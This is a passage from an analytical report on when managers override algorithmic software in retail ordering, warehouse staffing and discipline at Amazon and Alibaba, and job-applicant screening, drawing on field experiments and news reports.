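Managers also override software that forecasts well but leaves out a cost they have to manage. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket managers moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, apparently because the ordering system did not account for the work of stocking shelves.

Suppose the software orders 60 cases for Saturday, but the staff can shelve only 40 without overtime. The manager moves 20 cases forward to Thursday. Storing them for two extra days costs perhaps €2, and she saves two hours of overtime at €20 an hour. By the software's measure, her change makes the order worse, because that measure includes the €2 but not the €40. She can be right without any private information about demand. The lasting solution is to add shelving costs to the software, so that she has no reason to intervene.

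But ordering early can also be a bad habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on an automatic ordering system, found that store managers put off orders when the system recommended one and rushed to order when it recommended none. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity. The researchers attribute this to behavioural biases. Some of the early orders may have had the same sensible motive as those in the supermarkets, but order dates alone would not show which ones.

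Managers also timed their overrides badly. They departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was precise, and complied more when it was imprecise and their own judgement could have helped. The researchers call this a compliance trap. Steady demand makes the task easier for the algorithm, but the researchers think managers find it easy then too, and so trust themselves. They think managers leave the task to the system when erratic demand makes it hard.

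Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found a related error in three experiments on predicting demand. People tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew something it didn't. Suppose a manager always gives her own prediction a weight of 30%. The software predicts 100 customers, but she expects 200 because a coach party has booked. She settles on 130, which relies too much on the software, and runs short of food. The next day the software predicts 100 again, and she has only a vague feeling that 150 will come. She settles on 115 when she should have kept the software's forecast. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, since a manager who can see that bookings aren't among them has a reason to give the coach party full weight.

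A manager's goals may also differ from her firm's. *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, in the fresh-produce trade publication The Packer, reports that grocery managers override demand forecasts to avoid empty shelves, which limits how much waste the software can prevent. If a manager's boss notices empty shelves sooner than discarded produce, it is sensible for her to over-order, even though this is expensive for the company. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon's warehouse managers similarly found loopholes to add staff hours when software recommended fewer people than they wanted.

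Retailers are giving ordering software more to do. Dollar General, an American discount chain, uses a single platform to manage ordering schedules, lead times, supplier coordination and fulfilment methods (Stroh, 2026, *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*). Managers may have fewer good reasons to override a system that covers more of the supply chain, because it can take account of more costs, though it won't include the work of shelving unless someone adds that.

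### How far results on stock apply to shifts

To improve overrides, a firm first has to find out why managers make them. If managers have information the software lacks, the firm should give them an easy way to enter it, preferably in the forecast. If they are protecting something the software doesn't account for, such as the shelving crew's Saturday, the firm should decide whether it cares about that too and change the software's objective if it does. Tighter limits on overrides make sense mainly when managers override out of habit or because of a bad incentive.

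This reasoning should apply to rosters as well as to stock. Managers' forecasts are probably most useful where the software has little history, for instance in a new store or after a change in opening hours. Managers also have more private information about staff than about car parts, such as who is ill, who has an exam on Friday or who refuses to work with a certain colleague. So overrides may well help more often in scheduling than in the stocking experiment, although no comparable experiment on shifts has shown this.

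A habit of rounding up does little harm with high-margin parts, though it could be expensive with staff, because a shop can sell a leftover part next month but can't save an idle cashier's hour for a busier day. In the example above, ordering a few too many parts cost little, whereas the extra late shift for the concert cost €60. If each of the 12 extra customers is worth €10 and the shop would otherwise lose them all, the manager gains €60 when she is right about the concert and loses €60 when she is wrong, so she should add the shift only if she is more than 50% sure.

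Experiments on shifts are also harder to run. The car-parts researchers could apply the software's decision to one part in one store and leave everything else alone. But the shifts in a store depend on each other, so blocking one of a manager's edits may force her to change three more. Researchers would have to randomise whole stores, as the Gap researchers did, or whole weeks. They would then have dozens of units to compare instead of hundreds of thousands, so a 5% rise or fall in profit would be much harder to detect.

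## Assigning and pacing work in warehouses

Firms have handed software three decisions about managing warehouse work, to different degrees. In large warehouses, software usually picks a worker's next task without a supervisor. It increasingly recommends how many people to assign to each area, though managers often disagree with the recommendations. Software also measures how fast each person works and, at Amazon at least, can generate a warning or dismissal that takes effect unless someone cancels it.

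### Choosing the next task

At Amazon's flagship warehouse near Seattle, robots carry shelves of products to workers who stand at fixed stations. When a worker puts a new product on a shelf, cameras identify it and beams of light show which compartments it might fit into, according to a 2021 article in Bloomberg Businessweek. The worker has little left to decide, and the supervisor has nothing to decide unless something goes wrong, such as a container getting stuck on a conveyor.

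On the warehouse floor, the person who overrides the software is usually the worker. The best evidence on why comes from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where packers receive instructions on which box to use for each order and which items to put in first. The algorithm that generates these instructions is designed to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packages with a switched box took about 50% longer to pack, according to Imdahl's lecture slides, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (2023).

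Sun and colleagues give two reasons for the departures. Sometimes the packer has a better solution because she has information the algorithm lacks, such as that a coat folds flat. In other cases the instructions are too complicated. An order with many items or odd shapes may fit the prescribed box only in one exact arrangement, and a packer who can't find it, or doesn't want to spend time looking, takes a bigger box.

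The researchers changed the instructions rather than pressing packers to comply. They used machine learning to predict which orders packers would switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those orders in advance. Packers then didn't have to try the small box first, give up and start again.

The trial ran for two weeks in 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For packages that the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, down from 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Another summary of the same paper, by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives the fall in switching as 30.1% to 24.5%. According to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year.

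Fewer switches probably explain only part of the time saved. If a switch makes packing take 50% longer, cutting the switching rate from 29.5% to 23.8% should reduce the average packing time by about 2.5%. The rest may have come from larger boxes being easier to pack, even for workers who would have kept using the small one. Switches may also have added more than 50% to packing time on these awkward orders.

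Under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so many of those packages may now ship in a bigger box than they need. Miller reports that box costs may rise but that the time saved is worth more.

The trial also shows that a firm can raise adherence by changing the recommendations rather than workers' behavior. The new algorithm more often recommended the box packers would have chosen anyway. This was a sensible response to complicated instructions, but it would work poorly if packers were switching boxes out of habit, because the algorithm would learn the habit.

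Workers may prefer to get their tasks from software rather than from a supervisor. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), whose work the UCLA Anderson Review summarises, ran a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Some workers got their lists of products to collect from a machine that seemed to be running an algorithm, while others got them from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Those who used the machine thought the process was fairer, and they picked about 16% to 18% more efficiently.

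Because the rule was the same, the gain must have come from who seemed to be deciding. A supervisor who hands someone a list of heavy items may seem to be favouring a colleague. When she stops handing out the lists, she loses some discretion but removes a source of arguments with her staff. The drawback for workers is that a bad rule may seem fair because a machine applies it.

### Moving people between areas

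Amazon's managers once used spreadsheets and instinct to decide how many people each part of a warehouse needed. From about 2014, the company had software engineers turn the methods of its best spreadsheet users into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions sometimes recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

In spring 2019 Amazon told managers at the Seattle-area warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. They could override it if they saw a problem, but executives wanted them to mostly leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the idea was to "let the train run into the wall" so that people would learn from the crash. He believed his team would have done better than the software at that stage. AutoFlow reacted too strongly to modest changes in demand, sending workers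 to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. The article reports that the software improved over time.

The company was therefore willing to accept some bad decisions to get better software later. If a manager prevents every mistake, the engineers may not find out what the software gets wrong. But the workers who were sent back and forth, and the managers responsible for the day's output, bore much of the consequences of those mistakes.

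In June 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing newer software called Full Facility Load Balancing, which recalculates staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who should move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the pilot focused on loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to have the software in all its North American fulfilment centres that use robots by the end of the year.

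Internal documents projected that the software could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, or about $28 per hour saved. Amazon disputes both figures, saying they came from hypothetical models. The projected saving depends on managers giving up the hours that the software classifies as unnecessary.

Many Amazon managers didn't want to follow the software's staffing recommendations. A second Business Insider report, which IT之家 summarised on 16 July, describes managers who ignored the recommendations, kept more people than the software calculated they needed, and asked engineers to turn the automation off. Amazon's documents also mention managers who "hid" hours by editing time records by hand. According to one document, good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model.

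Amazon planned to track manual changes more closely and then restrict how far managers could depart from the software. One planning document, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), reads: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon's measures of success for the year included fewer manual changes to staffing. That number would fall whether the software improved and needed fewer corrections or managers lost the ability to make them.

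During Amazon's pilot, warehouse managers could still get enforcement stopped, but they had to ask a product manager rather than switch it off themselves. Soon after the first test began, one warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to switch it off for the time being. Some managers wanted site leaders to have a kill switch. Relying on a product manager to answer messages may work for a few pilot sites but become much slower with dozens.

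Amazon told Business Insider that the report's central premise was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of American warehouses, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions, with better information from the software. It said the messages were comments from a handful of managers in a channel meant for constructive feedback, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It also said some of the quotations came from an early planning document.

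This is a fair reason not to assume that every Amazon warehouse had these problems, but it doesn't fully answer the report, which was mostly about Amazon's plans. Managers may well make the final decision in an ordinary week of the pilot, even though Amazon has tested a version in which they don't and has planned to use it more.

### Lost efficiency or missing knowledge

Amazon's documents describe the overrides mainly as lost efficiency, while the managers say they knew things about the warehouse floor that the software didn't. Both could be right if, as the managers complain, the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume.

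If a packing area has nothing to do for D minutes and the loading area is a w-minute walk away, a packer who moves there can work for D − 2w minutes before she is needed back. If the walk takes four minutes and the lull lasts an hour, she does 52 minutes of work that the firm would otherwise lose. If the lull lasts only six minutes, she gets back two minutes late without having done any work.

A manager who can see a delayed truck pulling in should refuse when the software recommends moving a packer. But if the manager refuses on every slow afternoon, the firm loses most of an hour per packer each time. Both kinds of refusal look the same in a log. Amazon could prevent some of the bad recommendations by moving people only when it expects a gap in work to last at least 15 minutes, but the software would still need to know about the truck.

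Some other complaints were about software faults rather than private information. Managers reported that the system prevented them from reassigning idle staff, and that workers couldn't accept new tasks while programs synchronised. One said automatic staffing changes caused packages to circulate around the building instead of being processed the first time. A manager doesn't need special insight to override the software in these cases, and the overrides should become unnecessary once engineers fix the faults.

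The complaint about differences between workers is harder to resolve. One manager asked whether the algorithm accounted for a tall, heavy man being much better at a physically demanding job than a small 67-year-old woman. Amazon's productivity tracking may already contain much of that information. But if the staffing software used it, it could give the same strong workers the hardest job all day, and might in effect sort people by age. A supervisor could also assign work this way, but she can ask the man whether he needs a break.

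Hidden hours are the best evidence for Amazon's interpretation. A manager who answers for the output of her own area benefits from keeping a spare worker in case of a sudden rush, even when another area is short of people and Amazon would be better off moving the worker there. Still, a manager with a good reason to keep the worker might also hide hours if she had no proper way to record that reason in the system.

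False records can make the next recommendation worse. Suppose 17 people handle 700 packages in an hour, but the manager records only 14 people. If the software learns from these records, it will estimate that each person can handle 50 packages an hour, when the true figure is about 41. For the next forecast of 700 packages an hour, it will recommend 14 people, which is too few to keep up, and the manager will have another reason to use 17 people and record 14.

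AutoFlow's history partly supports both readings. Managers complained in 2019 that the software overreacted, and it later improved, so Amazon could reasonably expect the same this time. But seven years later, managers made much the same complaint about Amazon's newer software. Amazon hasn't published a comparison of results when managers followed the software and when they didn't, so it isn't clear how much of their resistance was justified.

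### Measuring accuracy without enforcing everywhere

According to one of Amazon's documents, the company can't really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This argument has some merit. If the software recommends 14 people for the loading area, but the manager keeps 17 and they finish half an hour early, Amazon can't tell whether 14 would have finished on time.

Some predictions, however, are easier to check. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a separate system that plans labour a week at a time for more than 100 sort centres. Local managers can override inputs such as expected attendance. The system approves small changes automatically and sends larger ones to a regional manager, and it records the old value, the new value and a reason for each. If the software expects 90% of staff on Friday, the site manager changes this to 82%, and 83% turn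 up, the manager's figure was closer. Amazon can learn this without enforcing either figure, because the attendance figure in the plan probably has little effect on how many people come. Even so, the company wants to move this system towards full automation with minimal manual intervention.

To judge staffing decisions, Amazon needs to see what happens with both 14 people and 17, which it can't do if it enforces the software's staffing everywhere. It could instead randomly choose the days on which each building enforces that staffing. Every day, managers would record when they disagreed with the software and what staffing they wanted instead. Amazon could then compare labour hours, late packages and injuries on days with and without enforcement.

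As with shifts in a store, staffing in one area affects the others, so the trial should randomise whole buildings. Otherwise a manager who kept three spare people might seem to do well only because a neighbouring area was three short. The trial might also need to assign conditions for several days at a time, since a backlog from a Monday when the system's plan was enforced could make the manager's own decisions on Tuesday look bad.

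Amazon would also have to include in its analysis the days on which someone switched enforcement off. In a hypothetical trial, output averages 100 packages per labour hour when managers decide staffing. The software decides staffing on 100 other days, and output averages 102 on 90 of them. On the remaining ten, the software fails badly, output averages 70, and a manager has it turned off. If analysts drop those ten days as incomplete, the software appears 2% better than the managers, but over all 100 days it averages 98.8, which is 1.2% worse.

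A trial can even work without any enforcement. Amazon could randomly choose days on which managers have to give a written reason for each override. If adherence were 80% on those days and 50% on others, and labour hours were 1.5% lower, the estimated effect of following the software would be

1.5% / (0.8 − 0.5) = 5%

This estimate covers only the saving from decisions that the extra requirement changed. It assumes that the requirement affects labour hours only by making managers follow the software more often. If managers spent so long writing reasons that they stopped helping on the floor, the estimate would be wrong. But Amazon would still learn far more from it than from a count of overrides.

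Amazon could then try to predict which overrides are worth keeping. Imdahl describes a system that does this for planners who review a firm's orders. It automated more than 70% of the orders and left planners those where a change seemed most likely to help. They changed 5.9% of the orders they still saw, and only 47% of those changes were improvements, even though a model had selected the orders. This suggests that it would be hard to write a simple rule for when a warehouse manager should be allowed to intervene.

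### Who can cancel a warning

Amazon's software also sets productivity targets and flags workers who miss them. Workers told Bloomberg Businessweek that a second or two in their average time for a task could decide whether they got praise or a warning. A supervisor may know that someone was slow because a conveyor jammed, but she has many people to keep track of. The warehouse near Seattle had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers, or about 32 workers per manager.

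The clearest evidence of automatic discipline comes from documents that The Verge, a technology news site, obtained in 2019. They described an Amazon system that tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings or terminations. Amazon said that supervisors could override the process, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. If both descriptions are right, the system's decision stood unless a supervisor cancelled it, so a worker's job could depend on a supervisor noticing the decision and having the time and confidence to cancel it. Neither description shows how often supervisors did so.

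Staff sometimes had to step in to correct the system's errors. During the pandemic, Amazon's software for handling personal leave jammed and sent many workers notices accusing them of abandoning their jobs. Human resources staff rushed to keep them from being fired, according to a New York Times investigation published by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The investigation also found that Amazon had fired some people by mistake. The right to cancel the system's decisions helped only the workers whose cases someone reached in time.

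Amazon has also overridden discipline on a much larger scale for commercial reasons. Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager at its Phoenix warehouses from 2020 to early 2022, said the company was so worried about losing workers that it rolled back the policies managers had to enforce. Write-ups continued, but managers joked that they didn't matter because human resources would exempt the worker anyway, Fortune (2022) reports. In this account, managers on the floor gained no control, because human resources made the exemptions and could stop making them once workers were easier to find.

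A supervisor who cancels a warning can't change the required pace that led to it. In December 2024 the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee published a report on injuries at Amazon. The report describes Project Soteria, the company's first study of what causes injuries in its warehouses. The committee concluded that Amazon knew working speed and injuries were related. The project recommended, among other things, suspending discipline for workers who missed speed requirements, but Amazon declined to adopt its recommendations. The committee had only some of the company's documents, and Amazon called the report selective and factually wrong.

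The French data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to how closely Amazon measured work. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses, €32 million. The regulator considered three indicators based on workers' scanner data excessive. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the other two recorded breaks in scanning of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

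The CNIL accepted that supervisors might need live data to help a struggling worker or to move people between areas, but not that they needed a month of detailed figures on everyone when weekly totals would do. This concern is separate from automatic dismissal, because workers can still be pressed to explain a two-minute pause even if a person reviews every flag.

Workers also change their behaviour in response to the numbers. EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson (2025) spent two years doing ethnographic research with workers at Amazon fulfilment centres on how they responded to productivity rates, tracking and managers' interventions. They describe some of the responses as "work games", an older term from factory studies for the ways workers bend a system's rules while still taking part in it. If a worker has learned to keep her figures looking good, she won't trigger automatic warnings, so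 a supervisor who relies on the system may miss that she is struggling, even after reviewing every warning.

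## Screening and choosing job applicants

A hiring manager can overrule the software's ranking of the candidates on her screen, but she usually doesn't know which applicants it filtered out, so she has no occasion to question those rejections. A warehouse supervisor who wants to cancel an automatic warning at least knows which worker received it.

### From advert to offer

Software can affect who gets a job before anyone applies. An employer that advertises online chooses an audience and a budget, and the advertising platform's software then selects who in that audience sees the advert, often those it predicts will click. People who aren't shown the advert may not hear about the job, and the employer has no record of them.

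Applicants usually face knock-out questions, such as whether they have a driving licence or can work weekends. The rules are fixed, and a wrong answer can end the application at once. PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines, also uses a vaguer filter for online applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) explain in *Voice AI in Firms* that software gives each person an engagement score based on how much detail they provided, and screens out those below a threshold. Recruiters don't get the chance to interview the people it screens out, including some they might have been happy to interview despite a short application.

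Software then ranks the remaining applicants. Workday sells tools for this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), one compares a CV with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

The next stage may be an automated test or interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit their answers online without talking to anyone. Employers now widely use AI to assess these answers. Applicants may drop out at this stage even if nobody is rejected. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment with four real job openings, which drew 4,323 applications. All the applicants were invited to an AI interview, but only 1,108 completed it. Some of the others had probably lost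 interest in the job, but some may just have disliked the interview.

A person usually draws up the shortlist and makes the offer, but software can influence these decisions too. In *Better Together*, recruiters who saw a report on the AI interview chose people with weaker CV scores and stronger AI-assessed skills than those chosen by recruiters who didn't see one. Recruiters may also stop checking the software's assessments. An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters paid less attention when the software was better.

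### Choosing among 50 of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. Knock-out questions remove 200 and an automated test removes another 400. The software ranks the remaining 400 and shows the manager the top 50. She hires five and rejects 45, so the software accounts for 950 of the 995 rejections, or about 95%. The firm tells applicants that a person makes every hiring decision, which is true of the five hires but not of most rejections.

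A count of overrides would not show how much screening software narrows a manager's choice. If she passes over the software's top five applicants and hires those it ranked 12th, 19th, 27th, 33rd and 48th, the log will show that she rejected all its top choices, even though all five hires came from the 5% of applicants the software showed her.

She may be allowed to open the other 950 applications too, but at two minutes each, that would take nearly 32 hours. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority over all 1,000 applicants but real authority over only 50.

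The firm may not lose much from this filtering. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants would be excellent, and the software includes 15 of them in the 50 it passes to the manager. A random 50 would include about five. The manager needs only five people, so she can fill every job with someone excellent, even though she never sees the other 85. If many of those 85 had taken a few years off to look after children, the filter would be treating them badly without any sign of trouble in the firm's results.

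To check the filter, the firm could add five applicants to each list, picked at random from those the software had removed, without telling the manager which ones they were. Over 100 similar vacancies, she would see 500 of these applicants, and about 45 would be excellent. If she wanted to hire far more of them than the software had predicted, the firm would know that something was wrong. The check would add only five applications per vacancy, and it would give the firm information that it can't get from the people it hires.

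### How many employers screen automatically

The usual figure is that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture for it. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview about the same research, credits it to the World Economic Forum.

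This figure is five years old and, like the OECD's 90% for algorithmic management, doesn't separate software that sorts applications for a recruiter to read from software that rejects them.

Reliable figures on how many employers reject people without human review are hard to find, but the number of applications gives some idea. The jobs that Bommasani and colleagues studied attracted 2,404 applications each on average, which the researchers consider too many for people to review. When there are fewer applications, people seem to look further down the list. The researchers cite work in which candidates ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

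A manager can therefore lose control even if her firm doesn't change the software. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. If the manager in the example still reads 50 applications but 3,000 people apply, the share she reads falls from 5% to under 2%.

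### Software that tries unfamiliar candidates

Like a manager, a screening algorithm that learns from past hiring gets information about how well applicants do only if the firm interviews them. If the firm has rarely interviewed people who studied at a certain college, the algorithm has little evidence about them and may keep ranking them low without ever getting the data to show whether that ranking was right.

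Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm that gives extra credit for uncertainty. In simplified form, a candidate's score is

predicted chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose 30% of 2,000 past interviewees with a familiar background got an offer, compared with 25% of 20 interviewees with an unfamiliar one. An ordinary algorithm would rank candidates with the familiar background higher. Another algorithm might add a bonus for uncertainty to each score. If the bonus is one standard error, a measure of how far the estimate could be off by chance, it adds about 1 point for the familiar background and about 10 points for the unfamiliar one. The scores are then 31% and 35%, so the candidate with the unfamiliar background gets the interview.

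The bonus shrinks as the firm interviews more candidates with the unfamiliar background. If it has interviewed 200 of them and still makes offers to 25%, their score drops to about 28% and the algorithm again ranks the familiar candidates higher. If the rate is 35% instead, the firm has found good candidates it would otherwise have kept ignoring.

The researchers tested this approach on a large American company's recruitment records for professional jobs. It selected a more diverse group of interviewees than the company's existing practice did, and those interviewees were more likely to be hired. An ordinary learning algorithm also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

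These are estimates from past data rather than results from a company that used the algorithm. They also measure quality by whether the company hired the person, so the algorithm learns to pick people its interviewers like, who may not be the ones who do the job well. Still, this kind of software gives managers more real choice, because it shows them candidates about whom they might have information the software lacks. In exchange, some interviews go to candidates whose applications look slightly weaker.

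### When managers overrule a job test

The best-known evidence on overrides in hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The researchers could not name the job but say it resembled data entry, test grading or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them see low-ranked candidates and hire whomever they preferred.

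The test seemed to help. After a location introduced it, new employees stayed about 25% longer. That matters because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, meaning cases where a manager hired someone with a worse colour while someone with a better one went unhired. They counted every such pair in a month's pool of applicants and divided by the largest number the manager could have produced:

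exception rate = [Y·g + R·(g + y)] / maximum possible

Here Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants she hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants she didn't.

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply, and a manager hires two greens and one yellow. She has chosen that yellow over three unhired greens, which counts as three exceptions. If she had hired both reds and one yellow instead, she would have made 19 exceptions, the maximum. Her exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%. The average in the data was 22%. Dividing by the maximum keeps a manager with few green applicants, or many jobs to fill, from seeming more inclined to make exceptions than she is.

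Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires stayed about 6% less time, even compared with those of managers at the same location who had similar applicants. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. The test also helped less where managers ignored it more often. It increased the time hires stayed by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

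The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers' exceptions brought in more productive workers. The figures therefore don't support the idea that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

They also compared exceptions with applicants the manager had passed over at first but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison may be a little unfair to managers because it leaves out any applicants they were right to reject for good.

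The study doesn't settle whether discretion is harmful. Nobody randomly gave some managers more discretion than others, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The data also don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow, she appears to have made an exception even though she followed the test. The main result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less often but still could.

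The result compares managers who made more exceptions with those who made fewer, so many individual exceptions may still have been good. At Zalando, the better half of the overrides raised profit. A firm that banned all exceptions in hiring might lose similarly good decisions, while a cap on the number of exceptions would mostly restrain the managers who did worst.

The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A head chef choosing a cook she will work beside every evening has better private information than these recruiters and a stronger reason to use it well. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

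### When software conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel tested hiring in which software interviews applicants but people still decide whom to hire. Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would decide whether to hire them. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Recruiters later reviewed each recording and transcript, along with the applicant's scores on a written test.

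| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

These figures include applicants who never finished the interview. In a survey of recruiters at the same firm, only 15% predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 61% expected the interviews to be worse.

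AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for interviews by recruiters. This is partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when they saw a problem, such as a long commute. Stopping early is an efficient use of a recruiter's time if she is right about the problem. The software more often kept going, which gave the person making the decision more information.

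The experiment also changed how recruiters reached their decisions. They scored their own interviews after speaking to the applicant, but scored AI interviews from a recording. Some of the rise in offers could therefore come from judging a recording rather than from the AI's questions. Recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test when an AI had done the interview, perhaps because they trusted it less. However, they don't seem to have simply lowered their standards. Among people who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by an AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a human. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

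The recruiters kept more control than the manager with 50 of the 1,000 applications, because they decided on each completed application themselves. But they couldn't ask their own follow-up questions about something odd in a recording without arranging another call.

Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. But 5% of the applicants assigned to an AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one, and another 7% had technical problems. The results come from one company hiring for one kind of job in one country. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he says voice AI is probably best suited for now to structured jobs with many applicants.

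### One vendor, 156 employers

An applicant who fails one employer's test can apply to another employer, but both may buy their tests from the same company. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used online games from the company pymetrics, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking.

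For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already did the job from random profiles in its database, based on how they played its games. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. An employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples, so the manager who chose them may have had more say over who got hired than one who later interviewed the candidates.

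Applicants couldn't replay pymetrics' games for 330 days, and the company reused their results when they applied to other employers. Someone who had played badly therefore applied to the next employer with the same results. The employers' models differed, but they often gave high scores for similar results.

Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each job had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% were not recommended for any, when independent decisions at that rate would have produced almost no such cases. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so the 4% is about 21 people. The researchers also compared the results with chance using each job's actual rejection rate, and found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

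It is less clear that the shared vendor caused this. Some people are weaker candidates for most of the jobs they want, so even separate, accurate tests would often reject the same people. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They point out that the pattern didn't appear in an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications from invented applicants to 108 large American firms. But the CVs in that study were about equally appealing by design, so they lacked the differences between real applicants that could produce the pattern.

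The software would have recommended these people for other jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people apply for only a few jobs, usually similar ones. When the researchers simulated applicants who applied more widely within related jobs, the applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

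A single employer could not have seen that an applicant who failed its test had also failed three others, because its records covered only its own test. Only the vendor, pymetrics, could follow one applicant across employers. Even a manager who reviewed every rejection at her own firm would have seen only ordinary low scores. Overruling one rejection would have given that applicant a chance at her firm but changed no results elsewhere.

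*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm need not shut anyone out. If every firm ranks applicants the same way and the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up may be at the top of the next firm's list. This holds when firms hire from a ranking and the top candidates leave the market. It applies much less when software uses a fixed pass mark, as pymetrics did, because an applicant who scores below it fails no matter how many better candidates have already found jobs.

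Pooling data from many employers can also hide racial disparities. American regulators look more closely when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When the researchers checked each job separately, about 11% of the jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and these jobs received 26% of Black applicants' applications. A vendor that audits its pooled results, as New York City's audit law appears to allow, could miss this. An employer could check its own jobs if it had data on applicants' race, but this was missing for about 60% of the people in the study.

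*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment service. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from a partly automated process with seven stages. Results looked equal overall, but there were disparities by salary and age, and for people who belonged to more than one group.

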